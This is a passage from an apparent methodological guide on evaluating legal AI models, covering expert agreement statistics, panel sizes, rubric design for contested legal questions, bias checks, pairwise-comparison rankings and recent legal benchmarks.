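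*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for a worked example. Two lawyers read 1,015 passages from French judgments, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and decided whether the court had applied the article without naming it. Both said yes to 425 pairs and no to 251. Only the first said yes to 83, and only the second said yes to 256. They therefore agreed on 676 pairs, or 66.6 per cent. The first said yes 50 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent, so independent answers at those rates would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. Kappa is (0.666 − 0.500) ÷ (1 − 0.500), or 0.33.

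Floro and colleagues attribute the modest kappa to the first lawyer's stricter reading, but that explains only part of it. If strictness had been the only difference, the lawyers would have disagreed on 173 pairs (256 − 83), but they disagreed on 339.

Kappa can also be zero when two raters almost always agree. As a check, the same two lawyers read 100 pairs that an AI filter had rejected. The first said no to all 100 and the second said no to 98, so they agreed 98 per cent of the time. But because the first lawyer never said yes, the agreement expected by chance is also 98 per cent, which makes kappa zero. An evaluator who looked only at kappa would conclude that the lawyers agreed less on these easy pairs than on the hard ones.

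Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of experts, and it also works when some answers are missing or when the answers are points on a scale. The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For questions with two results and a full set of answers, *D*ₒ is the average share of disagreeing pairs within an item. To find *D*ₑ, the evaluator pools the answers to all the items and calculates how often two answers drawn from the pool would differ.

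Alpha is good at revealing disagreement about rare categories. Van Dijck and colleagues found that three students agreed 95 per cent of the time about which passages contained a prohibition, but alpha was only .49. Most of the agreement was about passages none of them had marked. For powers, meaning the authority to impose duties on others, agreement was 89 per cent and alpha was .25.

Alpha depends heavily on which questions are in the set. Suppose the twelve lawyers split seven to five on the scooter question but answer nine settled questions unanimously, five for the authorities and four for the citizen. Alpha for the ten questions is 0.89. If they instead split seven to five on all ten, with the majority favoring the authorities on five and the citizen on five, alpha is −0.05. The scooter question has the same split in both sets, but alpha suggests high reliability in the first and roughly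 chance agreement in the second.

Researchers often treat Krippendorff's alpha as a pass mark. Ovádek and colleagues repeat Krippendorff's guideline that values above 0.8 are reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and data with lower values should be discarded. The guideline suits data in which each item is supposed to have one value, so an evaluator who followed it would discard a well-built set of contested questions because the experts disagreed.

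Low agreement can still indicate a problem. Ovádek and colleagues list three possible causes: unclear instructions, experts who apply the instructions badly, and real disagreement about the concept. Including settled questions in the same batch helps to tell these causes apart. If the lawyers agree on those questions, carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement on the rest.

The evaluator must not remove a lawyer just for disagreeing with the others. In an example with three experts and ten rulings, Ovádek and colleagues show that dropping the one who disagrees most raises alpha from 0.596 to 0.843. They warn that doing so for that reason alone could count as fraud.

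### When a model seems to beat the experts

A model that always gives the majority answer would uphold the fine in the scooter case and score 100 per cent against the majority. Two lawyers agree with each other only 47 per cent of the time. It would be careless to conclude that the model is more than twice as good as the experts, because the first figure measures agreement with the majority and the second measures agreement between individual lawyers.

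But the two figures use different standards of comparison. Compared with a randomly chosen lawyer, the model scores 58 per cent, because seven of the twelve agree with it. That is the highest possible score on this question. The model's lead over the lawyers then falls from 53 points to 11, and those 11 points show only that it picked the more popular side.

A model that is no better than the lawyers can also appear to outperform them if it is compared with the majority answer while they are compared with one another. For example, a model that copies the answer of a randomly chosen panel member would match the majority 58 per cent of the time, while the lawyers match one another 47 per cent of the time.

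This could easily happen with the French data. A third lawyer settled the 339 disputed pairs, and the best combination of models agreed with the final labels 77 per cent of the time. The first two lawyers agreed with each other only 66.6 per cent of the time. Floro and colleagues don't claim that the models beat the lawyers, but someone quoting those two figures might. Against the same final labels, the first lawyer scores 91 per cent and the second scores 75 per cent. The first scores higher because the third lawyer sided with the first in 73.5 per cent of the disputes. This comparison slightly favours the lawyers, because whenever the first two agreed, their shared answer became the label.

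About two-thirds of the models' false positives, where they answered yes but the final label was no, were on disputed pairs. That is not far above the disputed pairs' 56 per cent share of all "no" labels. On each of these disputed pairs, one of the first two lawyers had also answered yes.

*Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, used a fairer design. The researchers took 8,000 comments with 20 human labels each and randomly divided the labellers into a prediction group and a group whose labels counted as correct. They scored their model and the prediction group against the second group, repeated this with new random divisions, and found that the model did about as well as three people pooling their judgments. An evaluator can do the same with lawyers, but she needs many questions because a random division can reverse the majority on a single question. If three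 lawyers who would uphold the scooter fine were put in the prediction group, the other nine would favour quashing it by five to four.

None of this shows whether a model is better at law than the panel. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that treating human labels as the truth assumes that the humans are better than the model. It gives a method for using imperfect human labels to estimate how often a model matches the unseen true answer. Dworkin would accept that the scooter case has a true answer, but Hart wouldn't, and if Hart is right, the method can't be applied to that case.

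### How many lawyers to ask

A panel is a small sample of a profession, and small samples are erratic. If 80 per cent of all suitable lawyers would uphold a fine, the chance that five independent lawyers split three to two, in either direction, is

10 × (0.8³ × 0.2² + 0.8² × 0.2³) = 0.256,

or about 26 per cent. If the profession divides 60 to 40, the chance is about 58 per cent. A three-to-two vote is therefore weak evidence about whether a question is nearly settled or wide open. The majority is also unreliable. When the profession divides 60 to 40, a panel of five sides with the minority about 32 per cent of the time, so a gold label taken from its vote would be the reverse of the profession's view in nearly one case out of three.

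Twelve lawyers give a better estimate of how the profession divides, but still a rough one. A panel of twelve will split seven to five or closer about 7 per cent of the time if the profession divides 80 to 20, and about 50 per cent of the time if it divides 60 to 40. The scooter panel's vote therefore makes an 80-to-20 division unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of lawyers who would uphold the fine runs from 28 to 85 per cent, so the panel doesn't show that most lawyers would uphold it.

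Agreement averaged over many questions is much steadier than agreement on a single question. Expected pairwise agreement is also the same for a panel of three as for a panel of thirty. The evaluator can therefore get a good baseline for a set of 200 questions without knowing the true split among experts on any of them.

With a fixed budget, she has to choose between more questions and more lawyers per question. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* calls this a choice between breadth and depth, and warns that keeping only the most popular label hides how closely the answers were split. Breadth would usually be better if every question had a right answer and she only wanted to rank two models, but she needs more than one lawyer per question to see that a question is contested.

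A reasonable compromise is to have five lawyers answer every question, then seven more answer the questions that divided the first five. Only the seven new answers should be used to estimate the split on those questions, because the questions were chosen for having divided the first group. The new lawyers should also answer some questions on which the first five agreed, because five lawyers will be unanimous by chance about 9 per cent of the time when the profession divides 60 to 40, and about 33 per cent when it divides 80 to 20. With three lawyers in the first round, those figures would be 28 and 52 per cent.

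### What legal data sets do with disagreement

Few builders of legal data sets have kept the information that these calculations need. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, found that the builders of every data set he analysed had removed all traces of disagreement. They often explained little about how they had turned the original labels into a gold standard. Van Dijck and colleagues report that Braun examined 29 publications, with an average Cohen's kappa of .76 and an average alpha of .677, only just above Krippendorff's lower limit. Those averages can include only the publications that reported a figure. Xu and colleagues, also in 2023, noted that earlier research on explaining predicted case outcomes had relied on a single expert, so it could not have measured disagreement.

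Recent projects are more open about disagreement, but most still end with one label, usually by having a senior arbiter settle disputes. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter resolved every disagreement and could overrule two annotators even after they had agreed on a solution. *HKJudge* (2026), a collection of annotated Hong Kong judgments, accepted labels from ten graduate students only after training them to match a prepared answer set more than 80 per cent of the time. Senior experts decided borderline cases. Such training makes labels consistent, but the students' later agreement partly reflects their having learned the same answers.

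For *ANNOTARES* (2026), which marks the logical structure of German statutes, the lead author labelled everything and other annotators labelled parts of it. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was between .893 and .926. Where disputes remained, the final label favoured the lead author in 12.7 per cent of instances and the other annotator in 2.9 per cent. The lead author may well have understood the task best, and the structure of a statute is less contested than whether a scooter is a vehicle. If the scooter case were labelled the same way, the final label would just be one lawyer's opinion.

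Van Dijck and colleagues measured how an arbiter affects agreement. They first told the students where their labels differed, without revealing the others' answers, and let them revise. Alpha rose from .49 to .71 for prohibitions and from .25 to .35 for powers. Then one of the researchers corrected what he saw as mistakes, and alpha rose to .98 and .64. He was supposed to leave genuine disagreements alone, but the researchers suspect that he mostly applied his own reading of the guidelines. An evaluator should therefore let experts correct their own slips, and treat any arbiter's view as one more opinion rather than as the correct answer.

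*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers model disagreement among annotators, argues that merging labels can erase minority views and is therefore a choice about values as well as technique. Merging is sometimes right in law. For example, a tool that tells clerks which form to use needs a single answer. For contested questions, the evaluator should publish every lawyer's answer, as Ovádek and colleagues recommend, so that others can check whether the conclusions hold when the answers are combined differently.

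*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) is the newest benchmark to treat disagreement as something to measure. Several attorneys compare responses on litigation, transactions, legal aid and other work, and choose the ones they prefer. One aim is to give each attorney a separate leaderboard, so that two lawyers with different tastes could see different models ranked first. These preferences concern the quality of a response, not which party should win, so they don't replace the two questions above.

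### Why expert panels are scarce

The main obstacle is the time the work takes. If each answer takes half an hour, twelve lawyers need 600 hours in total to answer 100 questions. Van Dijck and colleagues used students, who each spent four to eight hours a week in training for three months and another 30 to 50 hours labelling. They add that few people have the right legal knowledge, familiarity with the concepts and enough free time.

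Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *There is no free benchmark* why evaluation is harder in law than in other fields. Lawyers' time is expensive, and much legal work is writing that someone has to read to assess. Where quality is contested, they argue, an evaluation needs more annotators to average over individual preferences. An evaluator who wants to record the disagreement instead also needs the extra lawyers. Law also varies with place and time. Whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives, but the answer to a question about eviction can differ between neighbouring counties and change next year. A thorough test might therefore need a new panel for each county every year.

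No group is ideally placed to pay for this work. According to Guha and colleagues, companies that sell legal AI have the money but also a reason to choose questions that suit their products. Law firms have the lawyers, but they compete with one another and would rather keep useful results to themselves. Academics are more independent but short of funds, and public bodies usually lack technical expertise. Guha and colleagues suggest a consortium that shares the work, in which bar associations could credit participation towards lawyers' compulsory training. If money is very tight, they would spend it on tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to judge the answers.

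Academic journals generally expect authors to release their data, but once the panel's questions are online, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, which makes the questions much less useful as a test. The US government's tests of face recognition avoid this problem by using private data. An evaluator with one expensive panel could publish every lawyer's answers to some of the questions, so that others can check her method, and keep the rest secret for testing new models.

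## Writing a rubric that does not depend on which side wins

The panel's votes show that the scooter question is contested, and the lawyers' written reasons contain most of what an evaluator needs to write a rubric for it. The seven lawyers who would uphold the fine and the five who would quash it have given the best arguments for their respective sides. The evaluator can turn these arguments into criteria and give an answer credit for them whichever side it takes.

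### A rubric for the scooter case

The rubric below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tried it on real answers. Its first condition is that an answer fails if it invents an authority or misquotes a real one in a way that changes the meaning, however good the rest of the answer is. If graders only deducted a few points for a made-up precedent, a model could win them back elsewhere, and a lawyer who relied on the answer would still cite a case that doesn't exist.

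Vals AI applies a similar condition in *Legal Research Bench*, where one invalid source link fails the whole response. In 4.3 per cent of runs, the response met every criterion in the rubric but failed because a link was invalid or led to something other than the cited authority.

An answer that meets the condition can earn up to 20 points.

| Criterion | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
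| Disputed term and decisive facts | 3 | Says the case turns on the meaning of "vehicle"; notes that the scooter has a motor; notes that it is slow and quiet |
| Both precedents | 4 | For the pram and the motorbike, one point each for stating the ruling accurately and one each for applying it to the scooter |
| Best case for the fine | 4 | "Has a motor" explains both rulings; nobody rides a pram; a clear rule is easier to follow and enforce; answers the rider's strongest argument |
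| Best case against the fine | 4 | A slow scooter hardly threatens quiet or safety; the motorbike was built for the road; courts read doubtful offences in favour of the accused; answers the town's strongest argument |
| What the disagreement turns on | 2 | Says that two theories of the ban fit both rulings; explains that the choice depends on how much the ban's purpose should count |
| A conclusion that follows from the weighing | 2 | Gives a clear result; says why that side's case is stronger |
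| Confidence that fits the state of the law | 1 | Says how close the case is |

The panel won't have thought of everything, so a grader can accept another argument of similar strength in place of any in the table.

Each point is a yes-or-no decision. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) used the same format for a large set of rubrics in law and finance, and told experts to make each criterion test only one thing and to avoid penalising the same mistake twice. The scooter rubric doesn't entirely avoid double penalties. An answer that never mentions the pram loses two points for the precedent and also can't earn the points for arguments that depend on it. This is probably fair, because knowing a ruling and using it well are different skills, but the precedent ends up worth more than the table suggests.

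A rubric that gives each side four points can still favor one of them. If the arguments listed for the fine are easy to think of and those against it are obscure, answers that dwell on the town's case will score higher. A lawyer who would uphold the fine should therefore write the criteria for the town's case, and one who would quash it should write the criteria for the rider's. Each should then check that a good answer could reasonably be expected to cover the other's list.

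### Three answers scored

Suppose three models answer the question as follows (the answers are invented).

The one-sided answer upholds the fine on the grounds that a scooter is a "vehicle" because it has a motor, that the court treated a motorbike as a vehicle even with its engine off, and that a clear rule is easier to enforce. It doesn't mention the pram or the scooter's low speed, and it presents the result as obvious.

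The minority answer concludes that the fine should be quashed. It applies both rulings and sets out the town's case, except for the point about clear rules. It argues that "built for the road" is a better test than "has a motor" because the town banned vehicles to protect quiet and safety. It adds that the case is close and that a competent judge could decide the other way.

The uncommitted answer gives every argument for each side, explains what the disagreement turns on, and stops.

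| Criterion | One-sided answer | Minority answer | Uncommitted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed term and decisive facts (3) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both precedents (4) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Best case for the fine (4) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Best case against the fine (4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| What the disagreement turns on (2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusion (2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (20)** | **6** | **19** | **17** |
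| Answer key ("fine upheld") | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The answer key gives full marks to the one-sided answer, which is the worst of the three, and nothing to the other two. The rubric gives the one-sided answer a single point for reaching a clear result, and would have given it the same point for quashing the fine. Ignoring the rider's side also weakens the answer's case for the town. The best argument for the fine is that "has a motor" explains both the pram ruling and the motorbike ruling, and an answer that leaves out the pram can't make that argument.

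### How much a conclusion should count

The uncommitted answer scores only two points less than the minority answer. It loses two points for having no conclusion and one for leaving out how close the case is. A developer who chose models by these scores could end up with one that never reaches a conclusion.

Whether that matters depends on the task. A court can't end a case by listing the arguments, so a model that has to write a judgment must reach a result. It is better to cap any judgment without a result at, say, 10 points than to make the conclusion worth more, because the cap affects only answers that don't reach a result. If the conclusion were worth 8 points instead of 2, out of a new total of 26, the uncommitted answer would fall from 85 to 65 per cent, but the one-sided answer would rise from 30 to 35 per cent, because half of the conclusion points are for giving a clear result.

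The conclusion that matters in a memo to the rider is whether he should pay the fine or challenge it. The memo can truthfully say that the law is unsettled and still advise him to pay because a challenge would cost far more than the fine. That advice should earn both conclusion points, even though it doesn't say who ought to win.

Overconfidence is a bigger danger than indecision in a memo, so one point for appropriate confidence is too little. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) point out that lawyers can check an answer's citations, while people without a lawyer may treat the answer as the best guidance they can get. The paper proposes giving an answer no credit for how it handles uncertainty if it states an unsupported claim, such as a filing deadline, as settled law. A rubric for memos could fail an answer that tells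 the rider he is certain to win.

If the task is a forecast, the rubric should require a probability, because an answer without one hasn't done the task. A separate numerical score should measure the probability's accuracy. The rubric should also give less weight to the arguments for each side, since a model can forecast well without them.

Existing benchmarks differ in how much weight they give the conclusion. *PLawBench* gives the reasoning more weight than the conclusion, the facts or the statutes in its case-analysis tasks. LEGIT, a set of rubrics made from Korean judgments, gives half of all points for predicting the court's order.

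### The opposite-verdict check

A rubric can look neutral and still favour one side, because graders have their own views about who should win. The opposite-verdict check tests for this by reversing an answer's verdict while keeping its reasoning equally good.

1. The evaluator picks a strong answer, such as the minority answer that quashes the fine.
2. A lawyer rewrites it to uphold the fine. The facts, the precedents, the arguments for each side, the length and the tone stay the same, and only the weighing and the conclusion change. The new version might say that "has a motor" is the better test because visitors can apply it without guessing how much risk is too much.
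3. Lawyers who would uphold the fine and lawyers who would quash it read both versions and say whether the reasoning is equally good. If they think one version is weaker, the evaluator has it revised.
4. Other lawyers grade the answers with the rubric. Each of them sees only one version and doesn't know that there is another.
5. The evaluator repeats this with more answers, including some that originally upheld the fine, and compares the average marks on each criterion.

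Rewriting can damage an answer, so the originals should include answers on both sides. Suppose graders add *v* points for upholding the fine, and rewriting an answer in either direction lowers its score by *r* points. The version that upholds the fine will score *v* − *r* points more than the other version if the original quashed the fine, and *v* + *r* points more if the original upheld it. The average of the two differences is *v*. For example, if upholding answers score one point lower when they are rewrites and three points higher when they are originals (invented figures), graders favour upholding by one point and rewriting lowers the score by two.

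One pair of answers proves very little, because a small gap between two graders could easily be due to chance. In Nagl's study, German examiners often gave the same script very different grades.

If the check fails on enough pairs, the verdict is affecting the marks, and the marks for each criterion help explain how. A gap in the conclusion points suggests that graders are rewarding the result they prefer. A gap in the points for either side's best case is more surprising, because both versions contain the same arguments. It suggests that graders read the same paragraph more generously when they like the answer's conclusion.

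The evaluator should also compare graders who hold different views of the case. If each group favours its own side, she can use equal numbers from both. If even the lawyers who would quash the fine give higher marks to answers that uphold it, the rubric's wording is a more likely cause than their own views. Dworkin might say instead that the case for the fine is stronger and no rewrite could make the other side equally good. The evaluator can't rule that out, but it is less plausible if lawyers from both groups judged the two versions equally good before anyone graded them.

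A grader who gives every answer 15 points would pass the check, so the evaluator should also remove the pram ruling from a good answer and confirm that its mark falls. She can also run the check on a settled question, such as the sale of Alice's bike, where the opposite verdict should lose marks. As with many rubrics, one that passes all these tests may still be a poor measure of overall quality.

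The closest existing practice is *LegalScope*, in which Han and colleagues ask models to argue for and against a court's treatment of the same issue. The model writes each argument from scratch, and the researchers don't assume the two sides are equally hard to argue, so a difference in marks could come from the model, the case or the grader.

*LegalScope* also shows how hard it is to set the right level of strictness. Its rubric gives up to four points each for relevant citations, for keeping to the assigned side and the given facts, and for a valid argument. With an early checklist, the automatic grader gave three or four points 79.8 per cent of the time, so Han and colleagues made the rubric much stricter and then relaxed it again. On 200 answers that a lawyer also marked, the automatic average was 76.8 out of 100 with the checklist, 56.3 with the strict version and 71.3 with the final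 one, compared with the lawyer's 75.5. The abandoned checklist came closest to the lawyer's average, though it did little to separate strong models. The final version still agreed only weakly with lawyers on individual answers, so a similar average is little evidence that particular answers got the marks they deserved.

### Rubrics taken from court judgments

LEGIT is the clearest example of a rubric that builds in the winning side's view. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) presents LEGIT, which was made from 24,406 Korean district court judgments in civil and administrative cases. A language model turned each judgment into a tree, with the plaintiff's claim and the court's order at the top and the issues below. Each issue includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. The researchers checked and corrected the 300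 test cases by hand.

The model being tested reads the facts and the claim and predicts the court's order. It gets 5 points out of 10 for the correct order, up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on the issues, and up to 2 for mentioning the issues.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued after the insured person was found dead with a rice cake in the mouth. The policy covered only sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. Paramedics noted signs of choking, but the post-mortem didn't establish a cause of death, and a former husband testified that the deceased often drank and had fainted several times. The court accepted that the death was sudden and fortuitous, but dismissed the claim because the beneficiaries hadn't proved suffocation.

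Suppose a model discusses every issue in the tree, finds the paramedics' notes convincing and orders the insurer to pay. It gets 3 points, 2 for covering the issues and 1 for agreeing that the death was sudden and fortuitous. A model that writes only "claim dismissed" gets at least 5. LEGIT can therefore score a careful argument for the losing side below a lucky guess.

Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 concluded that the cause was choking, and call this a reasoning error due to "distracting evidence". They may be right, especially if o3 overlooked who had to prove the cause of death. But the paramedics' notes were relevant evidence, and a competent lawyer could have found them sufficient. The best model they tested, GPT-4.1, averaged 5.71 out of 10. Lee and colleagues treat the missing points as a sign of weak reasoning, but some may reflect defensible disagreement with the courts.

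The data set leaves out orders that depend on a judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison sentence, and treats the rest as determined by law. That removes one source of variation, but a simple yes-or-no order, such as the scooter fine, can still be contested.

To validate LEGIT, two groups of licensed lawyers used its rubrics to mark responses to 44 problems, and their scores agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.87. They judged whether a response mentioned each issue and reached the court's conclusion on it. Their agreement shows that lawyers can recognise a match with the judgment, but nobody asked them whether the opposite conclusion was defensible.

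Language models acting as graders agreed with one another more when they marked each issue separately than when they gave the whole response a single mark from 0 to 10, even though the graders giving the single mark could read the full judgment. This is a good reason to split a rubric for contested questions into small criteria.

An evaluator could keep LEGIT's trees and drop the court's conclusions. The trees record both parties' arguments, so a rubric for the insurance case could give points for discussing the paramedics' notes, the fainting and the burden of proof, and for explaining which matters most. A lawyer would still need to check the losing side's arguments, since a judge may summarise them in the form easiest to reject.

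### Rubrics that experts write

*Legal Research Bench* also rewards one result, but deliberately. Every rubric includes at least one item, with the highest weight, for the central legal conclusion. This is fair for its own questions, because Vals AI accepts only those with an answer objective enough for attorneys to agree on, but it is unsuitable for the scooter case.

PRBench leaves the choice to whoever writes the rubric. It has 500 legal tasks and 9,092 criteria. Lawyers based the tasks on their own work or on questions from clients. They wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each task, with weights from −10 for a severe error to 10 for something essential, and a colleague reviewed each task. Other experts then judged 93.9 per cent of the law and finance criteria to be accurate, relevant and well constructed.

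That figure is reassuring about plain mistakes but less so about contested points. A reviewer could approve a criterion such as "states that the fine stands" because they happen to agree with it. The high approval rate suggests either that few criteria were as divisive as the scooter verdict or that reviewers accepted views they didn't share.

Experts also disagreed about whether answers met the criteria. When two experts marked the same responses to 101 tasks, their agreement had a kappa of 0.589, so yes-or-no criteria reduce the room for judgment but do not eliminate it.

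Akyürek and colleagues define PRBench's "Handling Uncertainty" category as stating assumptions, asking for more facts, or explaining how the law applies to different sets of facts. That covers a missing prescription but not a disagreement about what the motorbike ruling means. A lawyer could still write a criterion about the disagreement under another category, such as legal accuracy, but none of the categories prompts her to.

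*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) carries a greater risk of favoring one side, because its experts write a reference answer before the criteria. It has 649 Chinese tasks, drawn from real requests for legal advice and exam-style questions, and 12,337 criteria. Several experts independently drafted a rubric for each task, and the drafts were merged into one. Shared standards cover common situations, including how to respond when the law is uncertain. The work cost about $154,000 for 872 tasks, some of which did not pass quality control.

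In one task, someone has mortgaged a car to B, pledged it to C and left D's repair bill unpaid. The rubric gives 10 points for saying that D is paid first, then B, then C, and penalizes ranking D's claim below the others. This is fair because the Civil Code settles the order. If an expert wrote the scooter rubric the same way, "the fine stands" might be worth 10 points, and the minority answer would lose half the points on a 20-point rubric.

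The quality control could also remove contested questions. Chen and colleagues had a large, a medium and a small model answer each task, and flagged tasks where the scores didn't reflect the models' abilities. On a contested question, the small model might happen to take the reference answer's side while the large one argues well for the other. The small model could then score higher because the rubric accepts only one side, and the task would be flagged. Experts approved every repair to the flagged rubrics, but the researchers dropped tasks that still failed to separate the models.

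To check the automatic grading, three experts used the rubrics to mark responses from six models to 50 tasks. On average, they put 90 per cent of the pairs of models in the same order as the automatic grader did. The experts and the automatic grader used the same criteria, so this comparison doesn't test whether the criteria favour one side.

*A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses ten criteria developed with expert input. They include factual accuracy, legal relevance, quality of reasoning, support from citations and practical usefulness. A careful answer for either party could have these qualities and score well. However, the tasks come from real disputes and their resolutions, and a grader who knows how a dispute ended may find the winning side's arguments more convincing.

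The benchmark also varies individual facts to see how the models' answers change, which is a good way to test reasoning without choosing a winner. If the evaluator removes the fact that the scooter is slow, a good answer should treat the rider's case as weaker, whether or not it still quashes the fine.

### Checking what the authorities support

Some evaluations grade the individual legal statements in an answer instead of its result. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric, developed with legal experts, for statements of law that models draw from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A grader first checks whether the statement expresses a legal rule, then marks qualities such as faithfulness to the source, generality and conciseness, and then gives an overall mark from 1 to 3. A final-year law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law marked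 100 statements based on ten decisions.

The experts gave statements from well-established cases an average score of 2.66 and those from recent cases 2.35. The two groups scored almost the same for faithfulness, at 2.97 and 2.94, and a recent decision may be clear, so the gap isn't evidence that models misstate unsettled law. The clear differences were in conciseness and in whether the statement could be understood without its source. When a language model applied the same rubric, its scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the experts consistently distinguished them.

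*LP-Eval* takes the court's text as its standard, which is reasonable for checking what a court said. It also rewards generality, which is riskier when lawyers dispute how far a ruling goes. "A motorbike is a vehicle even with its engine off" stays close to the invented ruling, while the more general "Anything with a motor is a vehicle" would decide the scooter case for the town. A grader should therefore give the points for stating a precedent to the narrow version and treat the broad version as an argument for the fine.

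Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal is the most neutral of these approaches. For every statement that could affect what a user does, a grader checks whether the cited authority exists, supports the statement, applies to the case, is still current and has the legal force that the answer gives it. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, but a "yes" that cites the 30-day rule would pass a simple citation check because the rule is real and concerns appeals.

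The grader gives each statement one of seven labels, including direct support, partial support, contradiction and "unsettled", meaning that valid authorities conflict or none of them decides the point. Taranukhin and Shwartz say that an argument can be properly supported even if it would lose in court, as long as the answer describes current law accurately, presents the argument as an argument and discloses the authorities against it. They would credit a model for identifying a conflict and penalise it for presenting one side as settled.

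In the scooter case, this treats overstatement by either side alike. An answer that says "the court has held that anything with a motor is a vehicle" overstates the motorbike ruling, and one that says "the court has held that quiet machines are allowed" overstates the pram ruling. Neither answer invents or misquotes a case, so neither would fail outright under the scooter rubric, but each should lose the point for stating that ruling accurately.

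The evidence for the proposal is still thin. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three short answers to each of six questions and did the labelling themselves, on 42 pairs of statement and source. That shows how the labels work, but not that independent lawyers would agree on them. Lawyers may well disagree about when a point is unsettled. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and perhaps more if the questions are hard.

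Checking each statement also can't replace the rest of a rubric. The one-sided answer could describe the motorbike ruling accurately, call its own reading an argument and still never mention the pram. A grader who checked only its statements, without a list of what it should have covered, could miss the omission.

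## Choosing between rubric scores and side-by-side comparisons

The scooter rubric gives the minority answer 19 points and the uncommitted answer 17, but that ranking is only as good as the rubric's criteria. In side-by-side comparisons, each lawyer relies on their own notion of quality instead of set criteria.

### From comparisons to a ranking

One comparison shows which of two answers one person prefers. To combine many of them into a ranking, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a strength, θ, and the chance that a grader prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

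P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)].

Answers of equal strength each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 0.69 has two-to-one odds of winning. Since only the differences in strength affect the odds, researchers usually set the strengths to add up to zero.

Suppose fifteen lawyers compare the three scooter answers (these numbers are invented). Ten prefer the minority answer to the uncommitted one, and ten prefer the uncommitted answer to the one-sided one. The odds are two to one each time, so the minority, uncommitted and one-sided answers have strengths of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. The odds multiply, so the minority answer should beat the one-sided answer by four to one, or in twelve comparisons out of fifteen. The model gives this estimate even if nobody has compared those two answers, so an evaluator with many answers doesn't need to have every pair compared.

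The calculation assumes that all the answers lie on a single scale. If ten of the fifteen lawyers instead preferred the one-sided answer to the minority one, the preferences would run in a circle. Each answer would win fifteen of its thirty comparisons, and the model would give all three the same strength, as if the lawyers had no preferences. The evaluator should therefore look at the result for each pair as well as the ranking. Strengths are also relative, so one answer would still come top even if all three relied on invented precedents.

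On contested questions, an answer can also win a side-by-side comparison because of its verdict rather than its reasoning. Suppose the panel of twelve compares two equally good answers with opposite verdicts, and each lawyer prefers the one that reaches her own result. The answer upholding the fine wins by seven to five, which gives it a lead of 0.34. This lead reflects only how the panel split over the fine, and an evaluator who took it for a small difference in quality would be grading the answers by their verdicts. She can avoid this by comparing answers that reach the same result, or by using equal numbers of lawyers from each side.

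### Fifty-one lawyers and two methods

To test whether side-by-side comparisons or rubrics better identify the stronger answer, researchers need a separate way to know which answer is stronger. Court outcomes can't reliably show this, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately created answers of differing quality.

The study used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen concern transactions, such as rewriting an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and fourteen concern litigation, such as answering the arguments in an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels, intermediate, good and excellent. The prompts differed only in a profile that set six qualities to that level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take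 a position and handling of ambiguity.

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then judged the responses. On each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, but not both. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
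| Individual judgments that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks on which "excellent" ranks above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a method put the three levels in the intended order, and random orders would average 0. The second row is the win rate, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

The comparisons look much better on the first measure than on the second because the first pools many lawyers' judgments. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each of 17 lawyers independently picks the better response 66.9 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time. Pooling doesn't help rubric scores in the same way, because if the rubric doesn't capture the difference between two levels, adding graders won't reveal it. The win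 rate matters more for an evaluator who has only one or two lawyers per answer.

In 66.2 per cent of cases, a lawyer's choice matched that of the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two levels. This figure doesn't measure agreement about the same text, because Claude had written 50 versions at each level and the lawyers usually saw different ones.

The most experienced lawyers agreed least often with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice preferred the higher level in only 55.7 per cent of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3 per cent. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance. They may also have judged quality by a different standard from the one in the prompt. For example, a partner who prefers short memos would count as mistaken whenever she chose one.

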